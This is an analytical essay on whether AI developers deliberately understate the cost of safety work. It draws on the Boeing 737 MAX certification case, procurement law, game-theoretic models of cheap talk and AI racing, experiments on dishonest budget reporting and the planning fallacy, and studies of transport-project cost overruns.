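# Do AI developers deliberately understate what safety work costs?

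## What counts as lowballing the cost of safety

Developers of advanced AI such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind devote some of their money, computing capacity and staff to safety work. Safety work means the testing, alignment research (research into making a system pursue the aims its developers intend), monitoring, security and review meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Whoever approves plans that include this work usually wants to know what it will cost. Lowballing means giving the approver a cost figure that one knows or believes is too low, in order to win approval. Direct evidence on whether AI developers do this is scarce. Aviation has a much better documented case, in which a manufacturer admitted that its employees had deceived a regulator and so avoided an expensive safety requirement.

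### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to its 737 Next Generation airliner. Before a US airline could fly the MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the aircraft was airworthy and, separately, how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group made the training decision, choosing a level from A to E. A pilot could complete Level B training within hours on a tablet, anywhere in the world. Level D generally required the pilot to train in person in a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars, while the airline lost the revenue the pilot would have earned by flying.

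Simulator training is a safety cost because it lets pilots first experience a dangerous failure on the ground. It takes time as well as money. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide in January 2020. Southwest Airlines had three of them for nearly 10,000 pilots. Requiring simulator training would have delayed many airlines' full use of their new aircraft.

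Boeing sold the MAX on the promise that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course. In December 2011, it agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably, and to reimburse direct training expenses beyond ten hours. The House Committee staff put Boeing's exposure under this contract at nearly $400 million. That sum seems to include 115 aircraft Southwest only had an option to buy; the 280 it had received or firmly ordered would have cost Boeing $280 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA reached even a provisional decision, Boeing announced in a press release that the simulator course would not be needed.

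The technical problem came from the MAX's engines, which were larger than the old ones and made the nose pitch up in one extreme manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn that no ordinary passenger flight includes. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. In June 2015 its employees told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in that manoeuvre. Boeing then widened the speed range in which the software could act, from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which includes the speeds around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but nobody told the Evaluation Group, which issued a provisional Level B decision in August 2016 based on the old description.

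The statement of facts that Boeing accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) describes what happened next. On November 15, 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because no one had told them. Both men now knew that the Evaluation Group was working from a false description, but neither told the group. A week later, one of them asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report because, he said, the system operated outside normal flight. He asked again in January 2017. The group agreed, and in July 2017 it published its report with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. MCAS activated during both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together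 killed 346 people on board.

A deferred prosecution agreement suspends a criminal charge while the accused company keeps to certain conditions. In this one, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and the families of the dead. The parties set the criminal penalty of $243.6 million equal to what Boeing had saved, using Boeing's own assessment of what simulator training would have cost. So Boeing had a figure for the safety cost it avoided, although the exact cost is uncertain. In 2014 one of the pilots had written of losing the company "tens of millions of dollars", while the House staff's estimate for a single customer exceeds the whole penalty. The Justice Department also found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

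In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, of every charge in the indictment that the U.S. Department of Justice had announced in *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* (2021). One juror saw the affair more as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", the aviation magazine FLYING reported. The case against the company lasted longer, as the department's running record of the proceedings, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, shows. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, the court dismissed the charge in November, and an appeals court rejected the families' challenges in the first half of 2026.

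Customers have fared no better so far. LOT Polish Airlines sued Boeing for $153 million, alleging fraud, but a Seattle jury rejected the claim in May 2026 after three hours of deliberation, Catchpole (2026) reported for Reuters. Chakraborty's *Boeing Beats LOT Polish Airlines in Historic 737 MAX Trial* reports that Boeing conceded at trial that its pilots had withheld information from the FAA, but denied defrauding LOT. The airline had to prove its case by "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence", a demanding standard for a civil suit. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are pressing a similar claim, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

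The company's admission therefore proves the case, though no jury has convicted anyone. Companies settle for many reasons, so an admission in a settlement carries less weight than a verdict after a contested trial. But the messages were written at the time of the events, and Boeing still accepted the statement of facts five years later, in a trial where it had strong reason to dispute it.

### Four tests

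Four features of the Boeing case separate lowballing from an estimate that merely turned out wrong:

1. Timing: the speaker gave the figure or claim before the approver decided.
2. Reliance: the approver based the decision on it, at least in part.
3. Knowledge: the speaker knew of a worse figure, or of a fact that implied one.
4. Gain: the speaker or the speaker's employer stood to benefit from the lower one.

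The definition says "figure or claim" because a company can understate a cost without misstating a sum of money. Boeing's pilots did this when they hid from the FAA a technical fact that might have raised the training requirement, and with it the cost of training. An AI developer could do the same by assuring its board that last year's safety tests will be enough for this year's model, which is implicitly an estimate of what testing will cost.

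The Boeing case shows that silence can count as lowballing. The 2015 briefing and the provisional decision that rested on it were honest, as far as anyone has shown. The deception began in November 2016, when the pilots learned that the old description was wrong and let it stand until the final report. A developer is in the same position if it quotes an honest testing budget, later learns that testing will take twice as long, and lets the board vote on the original figure.

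The definition of lowballing does not require the approver to rely on the low figure, since an approver who sees through it has still received it. Reliance matters because it shows that the figure influenced the decision. It also has to be shown separately for each approver. For example, deceiving the FAA did not by itself prove fraud against an airline.

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish, as an American procurement case shows. Nyle Hooper, an employee of the defence company Lockheed Martin, brought a whistleblower suit alleging that the company had knowingly underbid for an Air Force contract. The government paid Lockheed more than $900 million for the work after the award, according to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra. Lockheed argued that an estimate is a kind of opinion or prediction and so cannot be a false statement. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2012,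 holding that a bid can be fraudulent when it is not what the bidder actually intends to charge, Courthouse News reported. At the trial that followed, Lockheed argued that no one had produced a "true estimate" that the company kept alongside a false one, and the jury found in its favour. Anyone who accuses an AI developer of lowballing likewise needs to show not just that an estimate proved too low, but that the developer had a higher one, such as in an internal forecast, an engineer's memo or an earlier quotation for the same work.

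A company can give a false picture without any one person lying, if the people who know the facts are not the ones reporting them. The people at Boeing who widened the reach of MCAS knew about the change well before November 2016, but the two pilots who dealt with the Evaluation Group did not, so for some months the company was misinforming a regulator. Something similar could easily happen at a large AI developer, where the researchers who run safety tests know how long the tests take and the finance staff who write to investors do not. That would be bad management, but it would be lowballing only if someone kept the two groups apart on purpose, or learned of the mismatch and did nothing about it.

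In US government purchasing, bidding below cost for later gain is called "buying-in". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* describes it as submitting an offer below anticipated costs in the expectation of raising the price after the award or recovering the loss on later contracts. According to a companion provision, officials can reduce the opportunity for this by seeking a price commitment that covers as much of the whole programme as is practical. Such a commitment leaves a bidder with little to gain from understating its price.

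Boeing's contract with Southwest worked somewhat like such a commitment, because Boeing would have paid if its training promise had failed. The clause protected Southwest, but it also gave Boeing another reason to keep the FAA's training requirement low. This suggests that holding a company to a promise it made to one approver can lead it to put more pressure on the next.

### Other explanations for a gap

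Lowballing is one of several possible explanations when safety work costs more than a company told the people who approved it, or when the company does less of it than its plan implied.

The simplest explanation for a low estimate is honest error, where the estimator used what was known at the time and got it wrong. A critic of the Lockheed ruling objected on JD Supra that the government uses cost-reimbursement contracts precisely because nobody can predict what next-generation technology will cost. AI developers have a similar problem, since they must estimate the cost of testing a model that does not exist yet for abilities it may turn out not to have. But random errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so a long run of estimates that are all too low needs a further explanation.

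Optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect lower costs and faster completion than experience supports, could supply it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the MAX, told House investigators that he did not recall discussing the training goal with senior management because "we were very confident that we would meet Level B". Taken alone, that describes optimism. But the House Committee staff also found a May 2013 email in which Teal listed a change resulting from MCAS among the risks to the Level B goal. They found minutes from a meeting soon afterwards, of which Teal said he was unaware, containing a warning of a "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function. A person can see a risk and still feel confident, so the email does not settle what Teal believed, but documents of this kind can be used to check a later claim of confidence.

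Approvers tend to favour cheaper proposals, and this selection effect means the approved ones will include more than their share of estimates that happened to be too low, even if every estimator was honest and unbiased.

An understatement may also result from a change in circumstances. Boeing, for example, expanded MCAS after describing it. At an AI developer, a model may prove more capable than planned and so need more testing, or a legislature may add a review that nobody had budgeted for. This explanation holds only until the speaker learns of the change and has a chance to tell the approver.

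Finally, a company may estimate the cost honestly and later decide to spend less. According to the House Committee staff, Boeing cut 2,000 working hours in 2012 from regression testing (checking whether a change has broken something that used to work) of the MAX's electronics to lower the cost of the programme. An outsider cannot tell from this cut alone whether the original plan was honest, generous or already inadequate.

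Cost records alone will rarely distinguish between these explanations. If the errors mostly run in one direction, random error is unlikely, but optimism, selection and lowballing can all produce that pattern. Telling those three apart requires knowing what the speaker believed at the time, which means examining internal documents and testimony.

### Lowballing and pledge shortfalls

A pledge shortfall is the gap between the resources a company promised for safety work and those it delivered. It differs from lowballing, though people easily confuse the two, because the company overstated the resources it would provide instead of understating what the work costs.

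Suppose a developer's own researchers estimate that a piece of safety research needs 100,000 chip-hours of compute (compute is processing capacity on specialised chips, and a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), but the developer tells its board that the research needs 30,000. That is lowballing, even if the company delivers every hour it promised. If the developer instead promises its donors 100,000 chip-hours and delivers 30,000, it has overstated its spending without understating the need, which might be 20,000 chip-hours or 500,000. The research gets 30,000 chip-hours in both cases, but an audit of spending would reveal only the broken promise to the donors. The first question about OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute, probably the best-known promise of this kind, is whether the company delivered less than it promised.

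A shortfall can still be evidence of lowballing, for example if the company presented its pledge as the amount the work required. If the developer in the example later assures an investor that the research takes 30,000 chip-hours, its earlier pledge shows that it once had a much higher figure in mind. The developer may have a good explanation, such as that its researchers have since found a method that needs less compute. If it doesn't, the pledge provides the second number that Hooper could not produce against Lockheed.

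The other way to lowball safety work is to understate how long it takes. Managers might tell a board that a new model will get its full set of safety tests and still come out in June, when they know the tests will run until August. In June, they cut the tests short. In a construction project, the same understatement would lead to a cost overrun, because half a bridge is useless and the owner has to pay for the rest. Testing can stop at almost any point, so the understatement leads to skipped tests instead, and the board sees a release that is on time and within budget.

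A clean budget record is therefore rather weak evidence of honest estimating in safety work, but not every shortfall is suspicious. The managers may have believed the June estimate, or a rival's release in May may have changed their minds. The case for lowballing depends on whether they had seen the August estimate before the board voted.

### Safety costs and approvers at an AI developer

Safety work costs an AI developer compute, staff and time. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and monitoring it after release both use chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. The staff include alignment researchers, security engineers and people who attack a model to find its faults, and some developers also bring in outside testers. The time cost is mainly the delay to a release. Delay may be the easiest of these costs to understate, because it seldom appears as a separate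 item in a budget and how much it costs depends on what competitors do in the meantime.

The approvers want to hear different things. A board decides on budgets and sometimes on releases. Investors mostly want to know how safety work will affect profits and schedules, and customers ask whether a product is secure. A business partner may also have a say, as Microsoft did when it sat with OpenAI on a deployment safety board that reviewed risky model releases. All of them usually welcome a low safety cost. But a donor who funds safety research may respond better to a large need than to a small one, and a company that opposes a proposed rule has a reason to tell the regulator that compliance would be ruinous. Lowballing is therefore worth looking for only where a lower figure helps to win approval, since elsewhere the temptation is to exaggerate.

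The evidence in the Boeing case came to light because two public bodies investigated. House investigators collected about 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the FAA and other sources. Federal prosecutors obtained the pilots' messages, although the Justice Department says Boeing's response frustrated the first six months of their investigation. Most of the proposals that AI developers put to their boards and funders are confidential, and outsiders see parts of them only when a lawsuit, a securities filing or a former employee reveals them. These parts usually provide evidence for only one or two of the four tests. A filing may show what a company told investors and what it stood to gain, but not what it estimated internally. A former employee may know the internal estimate but not have heard what managers told the board.

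## Incentives to misstate costs, in models and experiments

AI developers' internal cost estimates are mostly not public, but economists and psychologists have studied when people in a similar position deliberately misstate costs and when they make honest mistakes.

### When a low figure pays

For a proposer who cares only about the outcome, lowballing is a gamble. A low figure raises the chance of approval, but it brings a penalty if someone discovers that the proposer knew it was false. The gamble pays when

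(rise in the chance of approval) × (value of approval) > (chance of detection) × (penalty).

Suppose managers want their board to approve a project that is worth 100 to them. The board will approve it with a probability of 50 percent if they give an honest estimate of the safety testing it needs, and 80 percent if they give a low one. The low estimate is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to them. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed 300, three times the project's value, to deter them. The penalty would have to exceed 60 if half of such lies were detected, and 1,500 if only one in fifty were.

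The criminal penalty in Boeing's settlement equalled what the company had saved on simulator training. By this calculation, a penalty of that size deters only if detection is certain. Boeing's total bill of about $2.5 billion was roughly ten times the saving, enough to deter if the chance of detection is at least about 10 percent. But most of that money compensated airlines and the families of people killed in two crashes, and a false figure that led to no accident would presumably have cost Boeing far less.

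Understated costs probably have a low chance of being detected in safety work, because developers can hide an overrun by cutting tests short. The penalty depends on who approves the spending. A company that misleads investors may face legal penalties, while a manager who misleads a board may risk only their job.

The calculation leaves out two important factors, conscience and the approver's suspicion. Laboratory experiments can measure conscience. Suspicion matters because a board that knows what its managers stand to gain will discount a low cost estimate, so the rise from 50 to 80 percent will shrink.

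### What an approver can learn from an unaudited budget

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a suspicious listener can still learn. In their model, a sender knows some fact and a receiver has to act on it, but the two would prefer somewhat different actions. The sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and the receiver cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

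Suppose, for example, that the true cost of safety testing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that managers always want the board to plan for 10 less than the true cost. Exact figures are then useless, because if the board believed them, every manager would understate the cost by 10. But managers can still credibly say whether the cost is "below 70" or "above 70". The board then plans for the middle of the stated range, either 35 or 85. A manager whose true cost is 70 wants the board to plan for 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so this manager has no reason to prefer either message. Managers with lower costs do better with the low message and managers with higher costs do better with the high one, so nobody gains by lying.

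Crawford and Sobel showed that signalling is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar. If the managers want the board's figure to be only 2 too low, they can credibly distinguish five ranges: 0–36, 36–64, 64–84, 84–96 and 96–100. If they want it to be 25 too low or more, no message carries any information.

In this example the lowest range is always the widest. Everyone would like to claim a low cost, so the board learns least from a low claim. This also hurts developers whose safety work is cheap. If testing costs 5 and the managers' bias is 10, the board will plan for 35.

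A board that reasons this way estimates costs correctly on average, though it makes worse decisions than it would with the true figures. Real boards may be more trusting, in which case lowballing works. They may also apply a rule of thumb, such as adding a third to every estimate. That gives even honest managers a reason to understate their costs, because otherwise the board will overestimate them.

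The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A board that can audit any figure it receives is closer to the second case, and it can treat a missing figure as a bad sign. Without an audit, how far the board can rely on a safety budget depends mostly on how much the managers themselves want the testing done.

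### Racing and skimping

Competition between developers is the most familiar explanation for neglected safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

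Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning instead of a rival at s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

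With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk for two fully hostile teams rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's.

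Nobody in this model reports a cost or approves anything. Each team knows what it gives up when it cuts safety, and it could announce the cut publicly. Similarly, a developer can tell its board that it will test an AI system for three weeks instead of eight because a rival is about to release one. This is skimping and may be reckless, but it is honest. The developer lowballs if it tells the board that testing needs only three weeks while believing that it needs eight.

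A race gives a developer a motive to lie only when someone with the power to stop the developer wants more safety than the race allows. Competition then strengthens that motive by making approval more valuable. If a close rival makes the project worth 200 to the managers instead of 100, the penalty needed to deter them doubles from 300 to 600. The warning about information concerns what teams know about their capabilities. It does not apply to safety budgets, because telling a board the true cost of testing reveals nothing to rivals.

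### Reasons to overstate

Some people at an AI developer benefit from a high estimate of what safety work costs. A head of testing who expects managers to trim every request has a reason to ask for more than the tests need, a kind of padding that accountants call "slack". Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, describe the same problem in ordinary companies, where a unit that overstates its costs receives extra resources that it can spend on perks or use to work less.

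Padded requests make it harder to find evidence of lowballing. Suppose a set of tests needs 100,000 chip-hours. The testing team asks for 140,000 because it expects a cut, and the managers tell the board 100,000. An email containing the team's request would look like the evidence that the whistleblower Hooper lacked against Lockheed, a higher private estimate, even though the board received an accurate figure. A higher internal number is evidence of lowballing only if the people who addressed the board believed it.

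Developers may also overstate their safety spending to look generous to safety-minded donors or investors, for instance by counting ordinary product reliability work as safety research. This is closer to falling short of a spending pledge than to deliberately understating what safety work costs.

An established developer may even want safety to look expensive. If a rule required every developer to run tests costing $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 percent. The large company might therefore tell a regulator that adequate testing is expensive, hoping for a rule that its rivals cannot afford. Companies that oppose a rule also have reason to exaggerate its cost, so the regulator may hear inflated figures from both supporters and opponents.

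These incentives can coexist in one company, so whether its figure is too low depends on who receives it. The testing team may request more money than it needs, managers may understate the cost to investors, and lobbyists may overstate it to a regulator.

### Sincere underestimates

People also underestimate when they have nothing to gain from it. One example is the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished while the researchers were still keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as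 it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average. That was still a week too early, although a difference that small could be chance.

Students who expected to take longer still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. A board dealing with sincere optimists like these could therefore do quite well by multiplying every estimate by about 1.6.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to impress the researchers. They asked 104 students to each name a piece of academic work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They told some students that the study would check the accuracy of their predictions, and told the rest only that it concerned student activities. Students who were trying to impress the researchers should have been more realistic when they expected a check, but both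 groups were equally optimistic. On average, students expected to finish the academic work in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For the other tasks, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74 percent sure of their academic predictions and met 37 percent of them.

This is good evidence that large underestimates can be sincere. It is weaker evidence about estimates written for a board, because none of the students needed anyone's approval.

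Further studies in the same paper suggest where the optimism comes from. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 3 percent about possible obstacles and 1 percent about past problems. They tended to blame earlier delays on outside, temporary causes. When the researchers told one group to connect relevant past experience to the prediction, that group's optimism disappeared. Students who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated how long the work would take.

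A later paper, *Backward planning*, notes that researchers have found the same tendency in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. It could easily affect an AI developer, too. Each new model differs from the last, so managers can blame the previous delay on a hardware fault or an unusually awkward model and sincerely expect the next round of tests to run on time. An outside tester who predicts a longer schedule may be right without the managers having lied. The outsider may also be too pessimistic, as the student observers were.

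### Honesty in cost reports

Accounting researchers have studied deliberate misstatement of costs. Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, had participants play managers who request money from a company's headquarters to cover production costs. Church and colleagues used a similar set-up, in which the manager knows the exact cost and headquarters knows only the range of possible costs. Headquarters pays whatever the manager requests within that range and never learns the true cost, and the manager's side keeps the difference. If the range is 40 to 60 and the true cost is 45, the manager can request 60 and keep 15.

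Both the chance of detection and the penalty are zero here, so someone who cared only about money would always ask for the maximum. Evans and colleagues found that managers often asked for less, giving up part of the gain to report honestly, or at least less dishonestly.

People show similar restraint outside budgeting. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies, with more than 44,000 participants, in which people could profit by misreporting something only they knew. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained. The evidence suggested that they mainly wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest.

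People find it easier to lie when others benefit too. Church and colleagues gave each manager an assistant, who in some groups received a share of the slack. Managers reported less honestly when the assistant shared the gain, whether or not the assistant knew about the misreporting. In a second experiment, managers who knew that the assistant preferred a truthful report were more honest than those who didn't know the assistant's preference. A manager at an AI developer whose colleagues all own shares in the company might see a misleading safety budget as a favour to the team, though that would be harder if colleagues openly objected.

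Managers in these experiments gain money by overstating costs and lose money by understating them. *Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Budgetary Misreporting* treats understated costs as anomalies, checking its results by excluding 26 participants who had at least once requested less than their actual costs or more than the allowed maximum.

The experiments therefore show that many people will give up money to avoid lying about a cost, but not how they behave when they would profit by understating it. They might lie more in that case, because a low estimate can pass for ambition and managers can tell themselves that they will find savings later. But understating a cost has a drawback that overstating it doesn't, since a manager who wins approval with a low budget may have to stay within it.

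The experimental evidence on deterrence is mixed. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, participants reported less truthfully when their pay depended more strongly on what they reported. They behaved better when their peers were honest, though less so when the pay incentive was strong. The effectiveness of the audit had no significant influence. This fits poorly with the simple decision model, in which a higher chance of detection should deter misreporting as reliably as a smaller reward. People may respond more readily to what they can gain than to the chance of being caught, but one experiment is weak evidence for this.

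### Competing for approval

Proposals at an AI developer usually compete with others, as teams seek the same chips and start-ups seek the same investors. In *Honesty in managerial reporting*, Schreck (2015) had participants report costs with and without competition, and separated the higher profit that competition can bring to lying from the feeling of rivalry, which can make people mind lying less. Honesty fell significantly when Schreck introduced rivalry but kept the profit the same. The purely economic side of competition weakened the preference for honesty only among men.

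Earlier experiments on whether competition increases cheating had given conflicting results, partly because competitive and non-competitive tasks also differed in how uncertain the reward was. Molnar and Paolacci (2024), in *Competition increases the magnitude of dishonest reporting*, controlled for that uncertainty and found that competition led people to tell bigger lies.

*Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) reports the experiment most like a contest for funding. Each participant playing an agent privately learned whether their project was good, worth $10, or poor, worth $2, and sent the message "High" or "Low" to a decision-maker, who could fund one project or none. If the decision-maker funded none, all the agents drew new projects and tried again. The decision-maker and the agent whose project was funded each earned that project's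 value, and the other agents earned nothing.

Even a selfish agent with a poor project may have reason to admit it here, because it may get a good one in the next round. In the main version, nine in ten projects were poor. If everyone else is honest, an agent with one rival earns $1.90 on average by lying about a poor project and $4.50 by telling the truth. With two rivals, the averages are $1.81 and $2.70. The gain from honesty is smaller because a rival is more likely to win before the agent gets a good project.

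Participants responded roughly as this reasoning predicts. Adding the second rival lowered the share of honest reports about poor projects by 13 percentage points when each group played a single game, and by 21 points when participants played ten games with changing partners. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues repeated the comparison with poor projects worth $3.50. With the second rival, honesty was 24 points lower in the ten-game version but 7 points higher in the single game, so the effect isn't entirely consistent. Honesty also declined slowly over the ten games. Agents who expected others to lie responded more strongly to the incentives than those who trusted their rivals.

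The agents were still more honest than purely selfish agents would be. In the versions where theory predicts that messages will be worthless, the agents told the truth about poor projects 40 to 50 percent of the time.

Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied which lies people choose when they pitch a project to an investor. A project manager privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and announced the number of stars. The investor then decided whether to invest 100 tokens, and the computer drew one of the three cards. A star tripled the investor's money, while a blank left 30 tokens. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed. Some managers met a new investor in each of the 27 rounds, while others kept the same one. Some competed with a second manager.

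| Share of announcements that were untrue | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| Two competing managers | 60.1% | 33.2% |

Keeping the same investor reduced lying much more than removing the competitor did, but it mainly reduced lies that the investor could catch. A manager who announces three stars and has none is certain to be caught, because the drawn card will be blank. Among managers who had no competitor and lied at least once, those who met a new investor each round told this lie on 28 percent of the occasions when they had no stars. Those who kept the same investor told it on only 1 percent. A manager who announces two stars can't be caught, because the drawn card could be a star or a blank. The rate of such lies hardly changed, at 52 percent of opportunities with a new investor each round and 47 percent with the same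 one.

The managers had good reason to avoid being caught in a lie. In the pairs that stayed together, investors invested 16 percent of the time in the round after catching a lie and 58 percent of the time when they had caught none.

Understating safety costs looks more like a lie the developer can deny than one that later events would expose, since a developer that promises three weeks of testing can stop after three weeks. A developer that returns to the same board every year has reason to avoid claims that later events can contradict, but concern for its reputation gives it little reason to be honest about how much testing a model needs. An approver can change this by asking for a claim that can be proved false, such as a list of the tests the developer will complete by a given date.

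Both contests concern a project's value rather than its cost. For someone who wants approval, overstating value and understating cost are close substitutes, since a project looks equally attractive whether its benefits seem 10 higher or its costs 10 lower. But results from students playing for about $15 may not carry over to executives with careers and fortunes at stake, who have more to gain from a lie and more to lose if it comes out.

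### Telling bias from deceit

A developer's private plans can show whether it lied about how long testing would take or was only optimistic. Managers who tell the board that testing will end in June will also plan for June if they believe that date, but if they expect testing to run until August, they have to prepare for August. Those preparations show up in the chips reserved for testing, the contracts with outside testers and the leave that managers allow staff to take. Such commitments are better evidence than a memo, because a team may pad a request on paper but rarely pays to keep chips it does not expect to use. The comparison fails if the managers deliberately avoided asking how long the tests would really take.

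Comparing the estimates a company gives to different approvers can be just as revealing, because optimism would lower all of them. If a company tells investors that a set of tests will cost little, and in the same month tells a regulator that the same tests will cost a lot, optimism cannot explain both estimates.

Errors that grow with the stakes are weaker evidence of deliberate understatement than they seem. In the simple decision model, a proposer understates costs more when approval is worth more, and not at all when approval is certain. The Waterloo students, by contrast, underestimated with nothing at stake. But sincere beliefs also respond to money. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* explains the bias by the pleasure people take in expecting a task to be easy, and reports that payments for finishing quickly make it worse while payments for accurate prediction reduce it. A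 manager who would get a large bonus for a June release may sincerely come to believe the release will happen in June. Fierce competition also lowers the winning estimates through the selection effect, even if every bidder is honest.

The timing of revisions is better evidence of whether a low estimate was deliberate. An optimist raises the estimate as problems turn up, before or after the vote, while a liar needs the low figure only until the vote and may need the extra money soon after. If a company's estimates often jump within weeks after approval, and nobody can point to anything the company learned in between, lowballing is the more likely explanation.

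A long run of low estimates does not prove deceit. Experience should reduce honest errors, because people can notice that they keep missing their dates, but sincere optimism can persist anyway. Students in a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two-thirds of their previous projects later than expected, yet students like them went on making optimistic predictions. Experience need not reduce lying either, and in the experiment by Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues honesty declined with practice. AI developers may not even have a long run of estimates to examine, because each has released only a limited number of major models and the tests change from one to the next.

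The students stopped being overoptimistic once they had to apply their past experience to the task in front of them, and an approver can demand the same of managers. A board could ask how long testing took for each of the last four models, how long the managers had predicted, and why this one will be different. Managers who were sincerely optimistic should then raise their estimate. If managers tell the board that all four rounds of testing took twice as long as planned, but repeat their original figure without giving a reason, they cannot easily claim that they had forgotten the earlier delays.

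## Statistical studies of cost overruns in large projects

There is no long series of cost estimates from AI developers, but records of road, railway and bridge projects go back about a century. A group of planning researchers has used these records to argue that the promoters of such projects routinely lie about costs. Their argument starts from a pattern that honest estimators can also produce.

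### The pattern in 258 projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices. The researchers spent four years collecting data on 343 projects but rejected 85, more than half of them because their overrun figures dated from before construction ended.

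The researchers defined cost overrun as the actual cost minus the estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation. A tunnel budgeted at $200 million that costs $270 million in the same year's prices has an overrun of 35 percent. For the estimate, they used the budget at the time of the decision to build, because they wanted to know how well informed the decision-makers had been. If they could not find that figure, they used the one closest in time, which was usually later and so probably more accurate.

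| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects. Average overruns were similar in Europe (about 26 percent) and North America (about 24 percent). The 16 projects elsewhere, all railways, averaged 65 percent.

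Flyvbjerg and his co-authors included every project for which they could get sound data, so the sample was not random. They suspected that it understated overruns, because managers of projects with large overruns have a reason to withhold the figures. Records from Sweden's Auditor General, which seemed free of this problem, showed significantly higher overruns than the road projects as a whole.

Estimates also did not seem to improve over time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in overruns among the 111 projects with a known year of decision, and they concluded that costs were underestimated by about as much as they had been 70 years earlier.

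### From the pattern to an accusation

They decided that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Cost estimates are usually too low, and by a wide margin.
2. Honest technical mistakes would fall about equally on both sides of the true cost, so they cannot explain this.
3. Sincere optimism could explain it, but forecasters would have learned from experience and become less optimistic.
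4. Estimates did not improve in 70 years, so optimism is not the main cause either.
5. Promoters gain from low estimates and rarely suffer for them.
6. Lying to get projects approved is therefore the best explanation left.

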